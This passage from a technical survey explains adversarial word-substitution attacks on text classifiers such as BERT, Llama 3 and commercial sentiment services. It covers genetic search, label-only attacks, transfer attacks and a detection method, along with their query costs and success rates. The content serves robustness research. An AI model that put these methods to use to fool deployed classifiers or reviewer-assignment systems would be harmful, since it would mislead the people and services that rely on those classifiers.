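These attacks can work from scores alone, without derivatives. In their work on reviewer assignment, Eisenhofer and colleagues nevertheless describe such attacks as computing a gradient from word-importance scores, and they have a sound mathematical reason for doing so.

Imagine fading a word out gradually. Let x_i be its vector, let b be the vector of the unknown token, and let the input at that position be

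x_i(t) = (1 − t) x_i + t b

At t = 0 the word is fully present, and at t = 1 the unknown token has replaced it. Write g(t) for the probability of the original label along the way. A gradient attack can compute the slope at the start:

g′(0) = (b − x_i) · ∂P_y/∂x_i

The slope is the limit of [g(h) − g(0)]/h as the step h shrinks to zero. With h = 1, the quotient becomes g(1) − g(0), which is the Replace-1 score with its sign reversed. With a fixed nonzero step, the quotient is called a finite difference, a standard way to approximate a derivative from function values alone. To motivate their score, Gao and colleagues began with the first-order approximation, noted that the attacker cannot obtain the derivative, and measured the change instead.

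Deletion fits the same pattern a little less neatly, because it also shortens the text and shifts the later words. We can give each word a switch m_i, which is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent. The importance score is the change in P_y when m_i goes from 1 to 0. A word can't be partly deleted, so no smaller step is possible.

TextBugger shows how interchangeable the two measures are. Li and colleagues ranked words by the derivative of the original label's probability when they had the classifier's weights, and by how much deleting each word changed the score when they didn't. They edited the words the same way in both cases.

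The two rankings can still disagree. Suppose that fading out "clumsy" lowers the score by 0.1t + 0.4t², and fading out "tired" lowers it by 0.15t − 0.03t². The full drops, at t = 1, are 0.50 and 0.12, as in the table, but the slopes at t = 0 are 0.10 and 0.15, so a ranking by slope would put "tired" first. The finite difference measures the drop over the whole distance, so it includes the curvature that the slope leaves out.

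In experiments, measured changes did better than gradient estimates. Averaged over eight datasets, Gao and colleagues' Replace-1 ranking cut an LSTM's accuracy by 63 per cent of its original value, while a ranking by the size of the gradient cut it by 16 per cent. (One entry in the published results is inconsistent; correcting it could raise the second figure to 21.) This was a weak test of the gradient, since its size leaves out its direction. Ren and colleagues tested it more fairly by using it to estimate the effect of each synonym. On film reviews, their gradient attack left the convolutional network at 37.43 per cent accuracy, while an attack that went through the text in reading order and chose each synonym by its measured effect left it at 10.00 per cent.

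Both descriptions of word-importance attacks are therefore defensible, because the attacks estimate the same kind of sensitivity as a gradient but do so by querying the model. A finite difference needs only two scores from the victim, which can be a model with hidden weights or a program containing a step that has no derivative. So an argument that rules out gradients for a model does not automatically rule out word-importance attacks on it.

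### What both families assume

Gradient attacks and word-importance attacks both score words one at a time. This can understate a word's importance when a text repeats itself. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", deleting either may lower the probability of "negative" only from 0.97 to 0.95, because the other is enough to support the label. Deleting both might lower it to 0.20. The gradient may also be nearly flat for both words.

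They also assume that the effects of changing individual words roughly add up. TextFooler ranks the words once, on the original text, and follows that order even after its edits have changed what the classifier relies on. PWWS fixes both the order and the replacements in advance. HotFlip recomputes its gradient after each edit but still compares sequences of edits by summing their estimated effects.

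Word-importance attacks depend most heavily on queries that take little compute and give repeatable results. Gradient attacks also need repeated runs of the model, though fewer. A neural classifier normally returns the same score each time for the same text, but LDA under Gibbs sampling gives topic shares that vary from run to run. Suppose one run estimates a topic's share with a standard deviation of 0.05, and deleting a word lowers the true share by 0.01. To measure that drop with a standard error of 0.005, the attacker must average 200 runs of the original text and 200 of the altered one. Ranking a thousand words this way would take about 200,000 runs.

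### Edits that change the meaning

TextFooler's success rates are evidence of faulty classifiers only if the altered texts still mean the same thing to readers. Jin and colleagues asked people to check 100 altered film review sentences. The labels these people chose agreed with those for the originals 92 per cent of the time, and the average similarity rating was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues also listed failures, such as replacing "shows" with "testify" to produce "One man testify the ransom money to the other".

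Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, thought that asking about similarity was too lenient, because sentences with different meanings can look similar if they share most of their words. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues set. In one case, TextFooler had changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In half of the altered texts, an automatic grammar checker found more errors than in the original. Readers asked to tell real sentences from altered ones were right 69.2 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

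Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search and tightened its filters. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, using human ratings to choose both values, and rejected any edit that introduced a grammatical error. These were the results against BERT:

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original filters | Meaning rating, stricter filters | Success, original filters | Success, stricter filters |
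|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The word filter made the most difference. Removing it alone raised success on IMDB from 13.9 to 87.1 per cent. Removing only the sentence filter raised it to 45.0 per cent, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 15.0 per cent. The version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues started from may have been looser than the published attack, since they give its word threshold as 0.5 and Jin and colleagues give it as 0.7. Even so, most of TextFooler's successes seem to have relied on replacements that readers would not accept as synonyms.

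Loose filters also distort comparisons between attacks. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same strict filters, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often (12.0 against 10.6 per cent), but it needed 4,432 queries, compared with 27 for TextFooler's search.

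The low success rates under strict filters are for synonym substitution, and BERT may be less robust to paraphrases that rewrite whole sentences. Some attackers, such as spammers, may also tolerate bad grammar as long as readers understand the message. *destroR* found a similar trade-off between success and preserving meaning on Bangla sentiment classifiers. Word-substitution attacks succeeded more often than attacks with tighter constraints on meaning, and BAE, the strongest, reached 54.2 per cent.

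### Finding important words with fewer queries

Ranking every word of a 200-word review takes 200 queries before the first edit. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) looked for ways to reduce that number. An earlier method, BinarySelect, deletes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal lowers the score more, and repeats until one word is left. It finds a word quickly but may miss the most important one. For example, a half that contains both a strongly negative word and a strongly positive word may seem to have little effect because the two cancel out.

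Belde and colleagues' hybrid method first divides the text into larger pieces, then switches to single words once a piece is short enough, usually a tenth of the text. One version starts with sentences, much as TextBugger does. In a review of 10 sentences with 20 words each, this version needs 10 queries to find the most influential sentence and 20 more to find the most influential word in it.

The savings over a whole attack are smaller, because the attacker still has to find further words and test synonyms. On IMDB reviews, successful attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, took an average of 425 queries with word-by-word ranking, 362 with the sentence version and 484 with BinarySelect. The sentence version lowered the success rate from 99 to 98 per cent and raised the share of words changed from 7 to 9 per cent. On Yelp reviews, it saved only 10 queries out of 329 against DistilBERT.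 Against Llama 3, a much larger language model, it needed between 436 and 459 queries on IMDB, slightly more than the 430 for word-by-word ranking.

### Detecting altered words by their importance

Defenders can use word importance too. The detector in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) is based on the idea that an altered text lies close to the boundary between two labels, where small changes have large effects. It ranks the words of an incoming text by importance and masks each of the top 20 in turn. A word's sensitivity is how far the classifier's internal vector for the whole text moves when that word is masked. A small recurrent network then processes the importance and sensitivity values in word order and classifies the text as altered or unaltered.

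Masking a word moved the vector about twice as far in altered texts as in ordinary ones, with average cosine distances of 0.028 and 0.014 when words were ranked by gradient. The ratio was 1.93 with this ranking and 1.88 with randomly chosen words, so the instability affects the whole text and not only its important words. A good ranking still helped the detector. For TextFooler attacks on an AG's News classifier, the detection score was 0.887 with the gradient ranking and 0.775 with random words. Defenders can easily obtain the gradient because they own the model.

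Tuck and Verma report detection accuracy above 85 per cent, but they trained the detector on equal numbers of altered and ordinary texts, and altered texts would usually be much rarer in real use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts were altered and the detector were right 85 per cent of the time on both kinds. It would catch 85 of the altered texts and wrongly flag 1,485 ordinary ones, so only about 1 in 18 of the flagged texts would have been altered.

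## Genetic and label-only attacks: search without a word ranking

Gradient attacks and word-importance attacks begin by scoring individual words. An attacker can instead change words at random and keep the versions that work best. Trying every version is impossible, because a text of W words with T possible replacements for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, or about 10^19 for 20 words with eight replacements each. A genetic algorithm searches a small part of this space by keeping a population of altered texts and producing new ones from the most successful.

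### The genetic attack

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, assumed an attacker who sees class probabilities but not the model itself, which rules out gradients. Their attack relies on one basic operation, which changes a single word:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many synonyms and skipping common articles and prepositions.
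2. Find its eight nearest neighbours among word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together, and drop any beyond a set distance.
3. Keep the four that fit the surrounding words best according to a language model.
4. Query the classifier with each, and keep the one that gives the wanted label the highest probability.

The attack creates the first generation by applying this operation to the original text 60 separate times. A text's fitness is the probability the classifier assigns to the wanted label. If the fittest text has that label, the attack stops. Otherwise, that text passes unchanged into the next generation, and the algorithm creates 59 children. For each child, it draws two parents at random, favoring fitter ones, and takes each word from either parent with equal probability. It then changes one more word with the same operation. The attack fails if it finds no text with the wanted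 label within 20 generations or changes too many words.

In the earlier example, the classifier gives "A tired and clumsy sequel" a probability of 0.90 for "negative". Replacing "clumsy" with "awkward" in one parent lowers that probability to 0.66, and replacing "tired" with "weary" in the other lowers it to 0.85. The parents' fitness values are 0.34 and 0.15, so the algorithm draws the first a little more than twice as often as the second. A child of the two has a one in four chance of inheriting both changes. That child, "A weary and awkward sequel", has a probability of 0.47 for "negative", so the label flips. Because the algorithm scores whole texts, it can find changes that work only in combination, which a ranking of single words may miss.

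The first generation takes up to 60 × 4 = 240 queries and each later one up to 59 × 4 = 236, so an attack that runs for all 20 generations takes up to 4,724.

Alzantot and colleagues attacked two small neural networks. One was an LSTM that classified IMDB film reviews with 90 per cent accuracy. The other predicted whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with 83 per cent accuracy on the SNLI dataset.

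| Task | Texts attacked | Limit on words changed | Success | Words changed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1,000 | 20% | 97% | 14.7% |
| Sentence pairs | 500 | 25% | 70% | 23% |

Repeating the basic operation on a single review, without a population, succeeded only 52 per cent of the time and changed 19 per cent of the words. Sentence pairs were harder to attack because the attacker could edit only the second sentence, which averaged nine words.

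Twenty volunteers then labelled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3 per cent of their answers matched the original sentiment. They also rated how much the altered reviews differed from the originals, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which Alzantot and colleagues call a small difference, although it is not far below the midpoint of 2.5. Adding 1,000 altered reviews to the training data taught the classifier to label those reviews almost perfectly but did not make it more robust on the test set.

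### Particle swarms, Markov chains and a fair comparison

Particle swarm search, which Zang and colleagues applied to text in 2020, also keeps a population of texts. According to Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) in *Searching for a Search Method*, it changes a word in each text, then mixes that text with the best version it has had so far and the best version any member has found. Zhang and colleagues (2019) used Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a Markov chain method that repeatedly proposes a random change and accepts or rejects it with a probability that depends on the result. They reported better results than the genetic attack, but Yoo and colleagues object that their method lacked the constraints that the genetic attack uses to preserve meaning. Yoo and colleagues also failed to replicate the results and left the method out of their comparison.

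For that comparison, they gave every search method the same synonyms and constraints, so that any difference in success would come from the search. These are their results against BERT with synonyms from word vectors, on single-sentence film reviews (MR) and the much longer Yelp reviews. Query counts are averages per successful attack.

| Search method | Success on MR | Queries | Success on Yelp | Queries |
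|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 17.6% | 12 | 29.9% | 61 |
| Words ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | 17.0% | 29 | 33.7% | 189 |
| Greedy search | 20.6% | 35 | 39.5% | 810 |
| Beam search, eight versions | 21.8% | 175 | 42.7% | 5,546 |
| Genetic | 21.8% | 516 | 37.6% | 5,098 |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% | 2,413 | 47.2% | 20,279 |

Without gradient estimates, greedy search and beam search must query the classifier with every replacement of every word before each edit. On MR, both still match or nearly match the genetic algorithm, if not beat it, with far fewer queries. Across 15 combinations of model, dataset and synonym source, the genetic algorithm used more queries than a beam search that keeps eight versions of the text in 11 and succeeded more often in only one. Particle swarm search and beam search had the highest success rates, but particle swarm search needed about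 six times as many queries on average.

When Yoo and colleagues capped the number of queries on the two sets of reviews, word-ranking methods did best at small budgets. Greedy and beam search overtook them as the budget grew, and the two population methods lagged behind. The permitted synonyms mattered more than the search method. On Yelp, the same beam search succeeded 42.7 per cent of the time with synonyms from word vectors and 95.6 per cent with those from HowNet, a database of word meanings. The original genetic attack allowed looser replacements than this comparison did, so some of its success may come from its choice of synonyms.

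### Why labels alone make the search harder

All the methods so far in this section use class probabilities to identify promising texts. With labels alone, the output is a step function, so a genetic attack would give every text that has not yet succeeded the same fitness, and selection would be no better than chance.

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, solved this by turning the problem round. Their attack, HLBB, starts with a text that already fools the classifier and makes it more like the original:

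maximise Sim(X, X′) subject to f(X′) ≠ y

Here X is the original text, X′ the altered one, f the classifier and y the correct label. Sim is the similarity between the two texts according to a separate sentence encoder. It changes gradually, and attackers can compute it on their own computers without querying the classifier. They need to query the classifier only to check whether it still misclassifies X′.

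To find a starting text, HLBB replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes or it has replaced 30 per cent of the words. It then tries restoring each original word. Suppose the original text is "A tired and clumsy sequel", which the classifier labels negative, and the starting text is "A weary and awkward follow-up", which it labels positive. Restoring "sequel" leaves the label positive, so that word can go back. Restoring either "tired" or "clumsy" changes the label back to negative, so those two replacements have to stay. After checking three labels, HLBB has reduced the number of replaced words from three to two.

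When several original words can be restored, HLBB first restores those that raise the similarity most, and stops when the next restoration would bring back the correct label. A genetic algorithm then searches for better synonyms for the words still changed, using similarity as the fitness. On IMDB reviews classified by BERT, the random start changed 20.1 per cent of the words. Restoring words reduced this to 6.0 per cent, and the genetic algorithm reduced it to 3.1 per cent.

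Maheshwary and colleagues tested HLBB on seven datasets. On IMDB, it lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.0 to 1.1 per cent, while TextFooler, which uses the model's probabilities, left it at 13.6 per cent and changed about twice as many words. TextFooler stops at its first success and rejects texts whose meaning has changed too much, whereas HLBB keeps improving its text and sets no minimum similarity, so the result doesn't mean that labels are more useful than probabilities. On single-sentence reviews, the average similarity of HLBB's texts was only 0.67. The comparison also leaves out the number of queries. In a human check, people gave the original label to 96 per cent of the altered IMDB reviews sampled and 92 per cent of the altered SNLI sentence pairs sampled.

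HLBB also succeeded more often than particle swarm search against BERT on SNLI (94.8 per cent compared with 78.9 per cent). However, it changed a larger share of the words (16.7 per cent compared with 11.7 per cent), although the paper's text states that it changed fewer.

### Getting more from each label

Labels are more informative near the boundary between two classes. A single change to an ordinary text usually doesn't change its label, but a single change to a text that barely fools the classifier often restores the correct one. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses these flips to estimate which words matter. When changing some of the altered words restores the correct label, the attack gives those positions more weight and is less likely to change them again.

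Yu and colleagues compared attacks on BERT under the same query budget. On IMDB, TextHacker succeeded 81.5 per cent of the time and HLBB 77.0 per cent, ahead of particle swarm search at 60.3 per cent and the original genetic attack at 50.9 per cent, even though the last two had access to the model's probabilities. An attack with more information can therefore do worse if it uses its queries inefficiently. On single-sentence reviews, however, particle swarm search did slightly better than TextHacker, at 74.4 against 73.1 per cent.

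*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) improves the restoring step. HLBB decides the order of restoration once, although each restored word changes how much the others matter. HQA-Attack recalculates the order after each restoration and continues until it can restore no more words. For each remaining replacement, it then tries five random synonyms and keeps the most suitable one that still fools the classifier. It uses five more synonyms to estimate which direction in embedding space raises the similarity, and looks for a replacement in that direction. This resembles a gradient step, but the attacker estimates the slope of the similarity measure, not of the victim's loss, so this estimate needs no queries.

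With 1,000 queries per text against BERT, the two attacks compare as follows:

| Dataset | Words changed, HLBB | Words changed, HQA-Attack | Similarity, HLBB | Similarity, HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 14.5% | 11.1% | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| AG's News | 17.8% | 11.0% | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Yahoo questions | 7.5% | 5.6% | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| IMDB | 5.6% | 3.6% | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Both attacks lowered BERT's accuracy to below 3 per cent on all four datasets. The drop was the same for both because the random start alone decides whether an attack succeeds in this test. Against a convolutional network on AG's News, for example, the random start changed 43.5 per cent of the words and left a similarity of 0.31 to the original text. The later steps repair most of this damage but do not have to meet any set standard.

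Liu and colleagues also attacked the sentiment services of Google and Alibaba, with 350 queries for each of 100 film reviews. On average, they changed 7.1 per cent of the words for Google and 6.2 per cent for Alibaba. In a separate check, ten volunteers gave the correct label to 87.4 per cent of the altered single-sentence reviews and 88.6 per cent of the altered IMDB reviews, about four to five points more than for reviews altered by HLBB.

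### Three label-only attacks in a row

Success rates are much lower when the final text has to meet strict limits. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) allowed 1,000 queries per text and changes to at most 10 per cent of the words, and required a similarity of at least 0.9. They ran three existing attacks one after another. Each started from the original text with the remaining queries, and the chain stopped at the first text that met the limits.

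To choose the chain, Chen and colleagues searched the 210 possible ordered sequences of three attacks from a pool of seven. They tested candidates on 100 film reviews with BERT as the victim, looking for a good balance between success and the number of words changed. They settled on HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. VIWHard uses a model of the attacker's own to guess which words are important without querying the victim. Chen and colleagues then used the same chain against other models and datasets, with 1,000 texts for each test. The success rates on AG's News were:

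| Victim | HQA-Attack | VIWHard | TextHacker | All three in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 58.9% | 18.9% | 43.3% | 60.3% |
| LSTM | 42.2% | 25.7% | 32.3% | 42.5% |
| DistilBERT | 32.5% | 12.2% | 9.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned for the task | 40.4% | 14.6% | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5, given only instructions | 19.3% | 45.4% | 19.5% | 60.4% |

The chain helps most when its members succeed on different texts. It beats its best member by 15 points against Qwen2.5, a large language model used without fine-tuning, but adds less than five points to HQA-Attack alone against four of the five victims. The gains also vary between datasets. On short film reviews from SST-2, the chain reached 52.3 per cent against the convolutional network, compared with 36.5 per cent for HQA-Attack.

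HQA-Attack alone succeeded on 55.8 per cent of Yahoo texts against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, but a chain of the three strongest individual attacks, starting with HQA-Attack, succeeded on only 49.5 per cent. This is puzzling, because adding attacks after HQA-Attack should not lower the success rate. The limits also let some ungrammatical texts through. Chen and colleagues list a successful example containing "coldly are now two signs".

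### Attacking without feedback

An attacker who can't query the victim while preparing a text must rely on surrogate models. Texts that TextFooler creates to fool one classifier often fail against others. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with HQA-Attack, aims for texts that fool several classifiers by a wide margin. To attack BERT, for example, it uses two other transformers, an LSTM and a convolutional network as surrogates.

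SEP-Attack computes each surrogate's margin, which is the probability of the correct label minus the highest probability of any other label. It combines the four margins in a weighted sum and ranks words by how much deleting each one lowers this sum. It then replaces more words than its final limit allows and undoes the replacements that contribute least. It repeats this ten times for each of four sets of weights, which are chosen to differ because the attacker can't know which surrogate most resembles the victim. It then selects from the resulting 40 candidates those whose margins remain low when it swaps a few of their words for close synonyms, because a text that fools the surrogates only with one exact wording is less likely to fool another model.

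SEP-Attack makes no queries while building the texts, but the evaluation allowed up to ten submissions to the victim and counted the attack as successful if any of them got a wrong label. An attacker with only one attempt should expect a lower success rate. On 500 texts from each dataset, the success rates against BERT were 70.2 per cent on MR, 58.8 on AG's News and 99.1 on IMDB. On Yelp, the rate was 93.0 per cent in the main results but 99.1 in a later comparison in the same paper. SEP-Attack succeeded on 75.3 per cent of 100 Yelp reviews against Google's service and 64.1 per cent against Alibaba's. Against the language model Llama 3, it succeeded on 65.0 per cent of Yelp reviews and 38.7 per cent of news items.

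Attacks that query the victim were limited to 100 queries in these tests and mostly did worse. On IMDB, TextFooler succeeded only 7.1 per cent of the time, partly because it would usually run out of queries before it had finished ranking the words.

### What each attack needs and what it costs

The query figures below come from different experiments, so they are only a rough guide. The TextFooler figures come from its original tests on BERT, and the figures for the genetic and particle swarm attacks come from Yoo and colleagues. "Short" means single-sentence film reviews, and "long" means full reviews from IMDB or Yelp.

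| Attack | What the attacker must have | Cost for each text |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | The victim's weights | About 80 forward and 80 backward passes for eight edits with ten versions |
| TextFooler | Class probabilities | 166 queries (short), 1,134 (long) |
| Genetic attack | Class probabilities | 516 queries (short), 5,098 (long) |
| Particle swarm | Class probabilities | 2,413 queries (short), 20,279 (long) |
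| HLBB | Labels | No count in the original tests; 1,000 queries in later ones |
| HQA-Attack | Labels | Up to 1,000 queries; 350 for commercial services |
| OASIS | Labels, and a local model for choosing the chain once | Up to 1,000 queries, shared by three attacks |
| SEP-Attack | Several other classifiers for the same task | None while building the texts, then up to ten submissions |

All of these attacks except HotFlip also need a source of synonyms, and several need a sentence encoder or a language model to check the altered text. Attackers can run these tools on their own computers, so the query counts don't include them.

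### Running these searches on a topic model

Genetic search could work on LDA in principle because it needs no derivative. The attacker would replace the class probability with θ_k, the share of the topic the attack aims to raise, as the fitness. Any program that returns θ is enough, even if it computes θ with random draws. Restoring words could also work if the attacker replaced the classifier's label with a test such as whether topic k has the largest share.

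Genetic attacks are difficult in practice under Gibbs sampling because each query takes a lot of computation. If the sampler makes 1,000 passes over a 5,000-word paper, drawing a topic for each word on each pass, an attack with 5,000 queries requires 25 billion draws, and each draw involves a calculation for every topic.

The results are also noisy, and selection makes the noise worse. Suppose that estimates of a topic's share vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that 60 altered texts all have the same true share. The highest of the 60 estimates will be about 0.12 too high on average. The genetic algorithm would keep that text as the fittest, although it is no better than the rest, and might stop at a text that fails in the next run. Label-only attacks would have even more trouble because they work close to the boundary, where a small random change can decide the answer, so a word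 that seems safe to restore in one run may not be safe in another.

Averaging over many runs would reduce the noise but multiply the computation. Variational inference avoids the noise, but every query still requires a full run of the update loop.

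## Untargeted and targeted attacks: any wrong label or a chosen one

HotFlip and TextFooler stop as soon as the classifier gives any wrong label. The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues continues until the classifier gives a label chosen in advance. This difference matters for topic models, because an attacker who wants a document to have more of a certain topic, or to be assigned to a certain reviewer, gains little by only moving it away from its present topics.

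### The two goals as margins

Write p_c for the probability that the classifier gives to class c for the altered text, and y for the correct class. An untargeted attack succeeds when some other class beats y, which means that the margin

M_any = max_{c≠y} p_c − p_y

is above zero. An attack with target class t succeeds when t beats every other class, which means that

M_t = p_t − max_{c≠t} p_c

is above zero.

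Suppose the target t is not the correct class y. If M_t is positive, t has a higher probability than every other class, including y, so M_any is positive too. Every targeted success is therefore also an untargeted one. M_t is also never larger than M_any, because p_t cannot exceed the highest probability among the classes other than y, and p_y cannot exceed the highest probability among the classes other than t. Under the same limits on edits, a chosen wrong label is at least as hard to reach as any wrong label at all.

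With two classes there is only one wrong label, and both margins equal p_t − p_y. Many papers test attacks on film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". TextFooler's success rates on those reviews are therefore also targeted success rates, although the attack is designed to accept any wrong label. Its success rates on AG's News are only untargeted, because that dataset has four classes.

The two goals differ more as the number of classes grows. With C classes, an untargeted attack is certain to succeed once p_y falls below 1/C (about 7 per cent for 14 classes), because the other classes then average more than 1/C. A targeted attack is certain to succeed only once p_t passes 50 per cent, although less can be enough if the other classes share the rest. In one of Alzantot and colleagues' three-class examples, changing "runner" to "racer" made "contradiction" the most probable class at 43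 per cent.

The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* describes the same two goals in terms of the loss. An untargeted attacker raises the loss for the correct class, and a targeted attacker lowers the loss for the target class. The survey adds that converting an attack from one goal to the other is usually straightforward. The attacker only has to replace one formula in the program, but an untargeted attack converted to a targeted one may succeed less often. It has to reach the boundary of the target class, however far away that is, while an untargeted attack can cross whichever class boundary is nearest.

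### A news text with three classes

Suppose a classifier gives a news text a probability of 0.50 for business, 0.30 for sport and 0.20 for science. The correct label is business, and the attacker wants the classifier to choose science. The table shows three possible edits.

| Text | Business | Sport | Science | M_any | M_science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
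| Edit A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | +0.05 | −0.30 |
| Edit B: business words removed | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 | +0.14 | −0.14 |
| Edit C: science words added | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.43 | +0.07 | +0.07 |

Edit A succeeds as an untargeted attack because sport now scores higher than business. It fails as an attack targeting science and makes no progress toward that label, since science trails the leading class by 0.30 both before and after the edit.

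Edit B shows why removing telling words may be enough for an untargeted attack but not for a targeted one. Suppose the removed words affect only the business score s_business, which falls by 0.92. In the softmax, the ratio between two classes depends only on the difference between their own scores:

p_sport / p_science = exp(s_sport − s_science)

The business score does not appear in this ratio, so sport and science stay at 3 to 2 however many business words the attacker removes. If business fell to zero, sport would have 0.60 and science 0.40. To get the label science, the attacker must either lower the sport score too, which is difficult if a business article contains few sport words, or raise the science score. Edit C raises the science score by 1.10, and the minimum needed is log(0.50/0.20), or about 0.92. An untargeted attack needs to lower the business score by only log(0.50/0.30),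 or about 0.51.

In real classifiers, a single word can count for one class and against another, so removing it changes several scores at once. Removing words can also produce the target label if that class already has the second-highest score, as sport does here. Because replacing a word also adds a new one, a synonym attack may produce its target label, but only if one of the permitted synonyms favours that class.

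### Experiments with a chosen label

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, built an attack around adding words. They mainly attacked a character-level network that sorts short encyclopedia descriptions from the DBpedia dataset into 14 classes, such as company, building and film. They first collected phrases typical of each class. For every training text, they computed the derivative of the loss with respect to each character and kept the 50 characters with the largest values. They counted a word as important if it contained at least three of these characters, and used the most frequent important words in each class as its typical phrases. For buildings, the top three were "historic", "building" and "church".

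The attacker then inserts phrases typical of the target class near the words that matter most for the current label. Adding "historic" to a description of the Uganda Securities Exchange changed the prediction from company (99.7 per cent) to building (88.6 per cent). When single words looked out of place, Liang and colleagues combined several phrases into a whole sentence. They changed the label of a text about a light aircraft from means of transportation to film by adding an invented claim that the aircraft had appeared in an American romantic movie.

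They also misspelled or removed words that supported the original label. Removal alone was often not enough to change the label. Deleting "British" from a description of a television series lowered the probability of film from 95.5 to 60.5 per cent, but film remained the predicted label. In another text, a removal, an insertion and a misspelling each failed to change the label alone, but together they changed it from building to means of transportation.

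In their main test, Liang and colleagues altered one description of a means of transportation so that the classifier assigned it to each of the other 13 classes in turn. They then altered one text from each of those 13 classes so that it was assigned to a single other class. Of the 26 altered texts, 24 contained at least one inserted phrase, one needed only a removal, and one needed only a misspelling. The transportation text needed more than five edits per target on average, compared with about 2.5 for the other 13 texts. Some of those 13 texts may have had easy targets, since Liang and colleagues do not explain how they chose them.

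These results show that an attacker can reach distant classes, but they don't show how often. Liang and colleagues made each altered text partly by hand, in about 15 minutes, and report no success rate over a fixed set of texts. Their edits are also less restricted than synonym replacement. For example, adding an invented film appearance to a description of an aircraft makes the text false, although a reader can still see that it describes an aircraft. In a test, 23 students classified the altered texts about as accurately as the originals (94.8 against 94.2 per cent) and located only 12 of 594 changes.

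One of their misspellings shows that the two goals can nearly coincide even with 14 classes. Changing "film" to "flim" in a description of a film comedy moved the label from film, at 99.6 per cent, to company, at 99.0 per cent. Liang and colleagues list the derivatives of the loss for each of these two classes at the four altered letters. Each derivative for company is about 240 times as large as the one for film and has the opposite sign. When two classes hold nearly all the probability, the softmax implies a ratio of p_y/(1 − p_y), which here is 0.996/0.004, or 249. Company was therefore probably the only serious alternative for this text, and an attacker who only pushed the classifier away from film would have chosen the same swaps. The difference in size is also useful in practice, because when a classifier is very confident, the loss for the correct class is almost flat but the loss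 for a target class still has a steep gradient.

Alzantot and colleagues tried to make a three-class classifier of sentence pairs change "entailment" to "contradiction" and the reverse. They succeeded 70 per cent of the time, counting pairs that came out as "neutral" as failures. Their success rate on two-class film reviews was 97 per cent, but the chosen label may not explain the difference, because the reviews were also far longer. Neither Alzantot and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues ran an untargeted attack on the classifier they had targeted, so their experiments do not show how much choosing a label lowers the success rate.

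### Were most earlier attacks untargeted?

In their paper on reviewer assignment, Eisenhofer and colleagues wrote that most earlier attacks on text classifiers were untargeted, and that their own task differed because it needed a particular outcome. They listed ten earlier works. One way to check the statement is to compare the original papers with Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, who rebuilt 16 published attacks in a single software library. They split each attack into a goal, a set of limits on the edits, a way of changing words and a search method. Seven of the ten listed works compare as follows:

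| Attack | Goal in TextAttack | Goal in the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | not included | any wrong label (two classes) |
| HotFlip | untargeted | any wrong label |
| DeepWordBug | untargeted or targeted | any wrong label |
| TextBugger | untargeted | any wrong label |
| PWWS | untargeted | any wrong label |
| TextFooler | untargeted | any wrong label |
| Genetic attack | untargeted | a chosen label |

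Six of the ten are untargeted in their original form, so the statement holds however one classifies the three by Eger et al., Iyyer et al. and Liu et al.

The terms "targeted" and "untargeted" are not always applied reliably, however. Jin and colleagues conclude that TextFooler generates "targeted adversarial texts", yet their procedure accepts any change of label. TextAttack includes DeepWordBug with both goals, but Gao and colleagues describe their aim only as making the classifier misclassify a text. The genetic attack is the clearest mismatch, because the TextAttack version accepts any wrong label rather than a chosen one. This makes no difference on film reviews, but it makes the task easier on sentence pairs, where a neutral result counts as a success. The TextAttack version's success rates on sentence pairs are therefore not comparable with the original 70 per cent.

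Targeted attacks were therefore less common in earlier work, but not new. Eisenhofer and colleagues' list omits the DBpedia attack, which can aim at any of 14 classes. They also described untargeted attacks as removing individual features. That description fits only loosely, because most of the attacks in the table replace or misspell words and use deletion, if at all, to decide where to edit. A clearer difference from these attacks is that reviewer assignment outputs a ranking.

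### Passing rivals in a ranking

A classifier in effect ranks its classes, and only first place counts. A search engine ranks documents, and an attacker may be content with fifth place. Write f(q, d) for the score of document d for the query q. To finish in place r or higher, the altered document d̃ must beat the rival with the r-th highest score:

f(q, d̃) − (r-th highest score among the rivals) > 0

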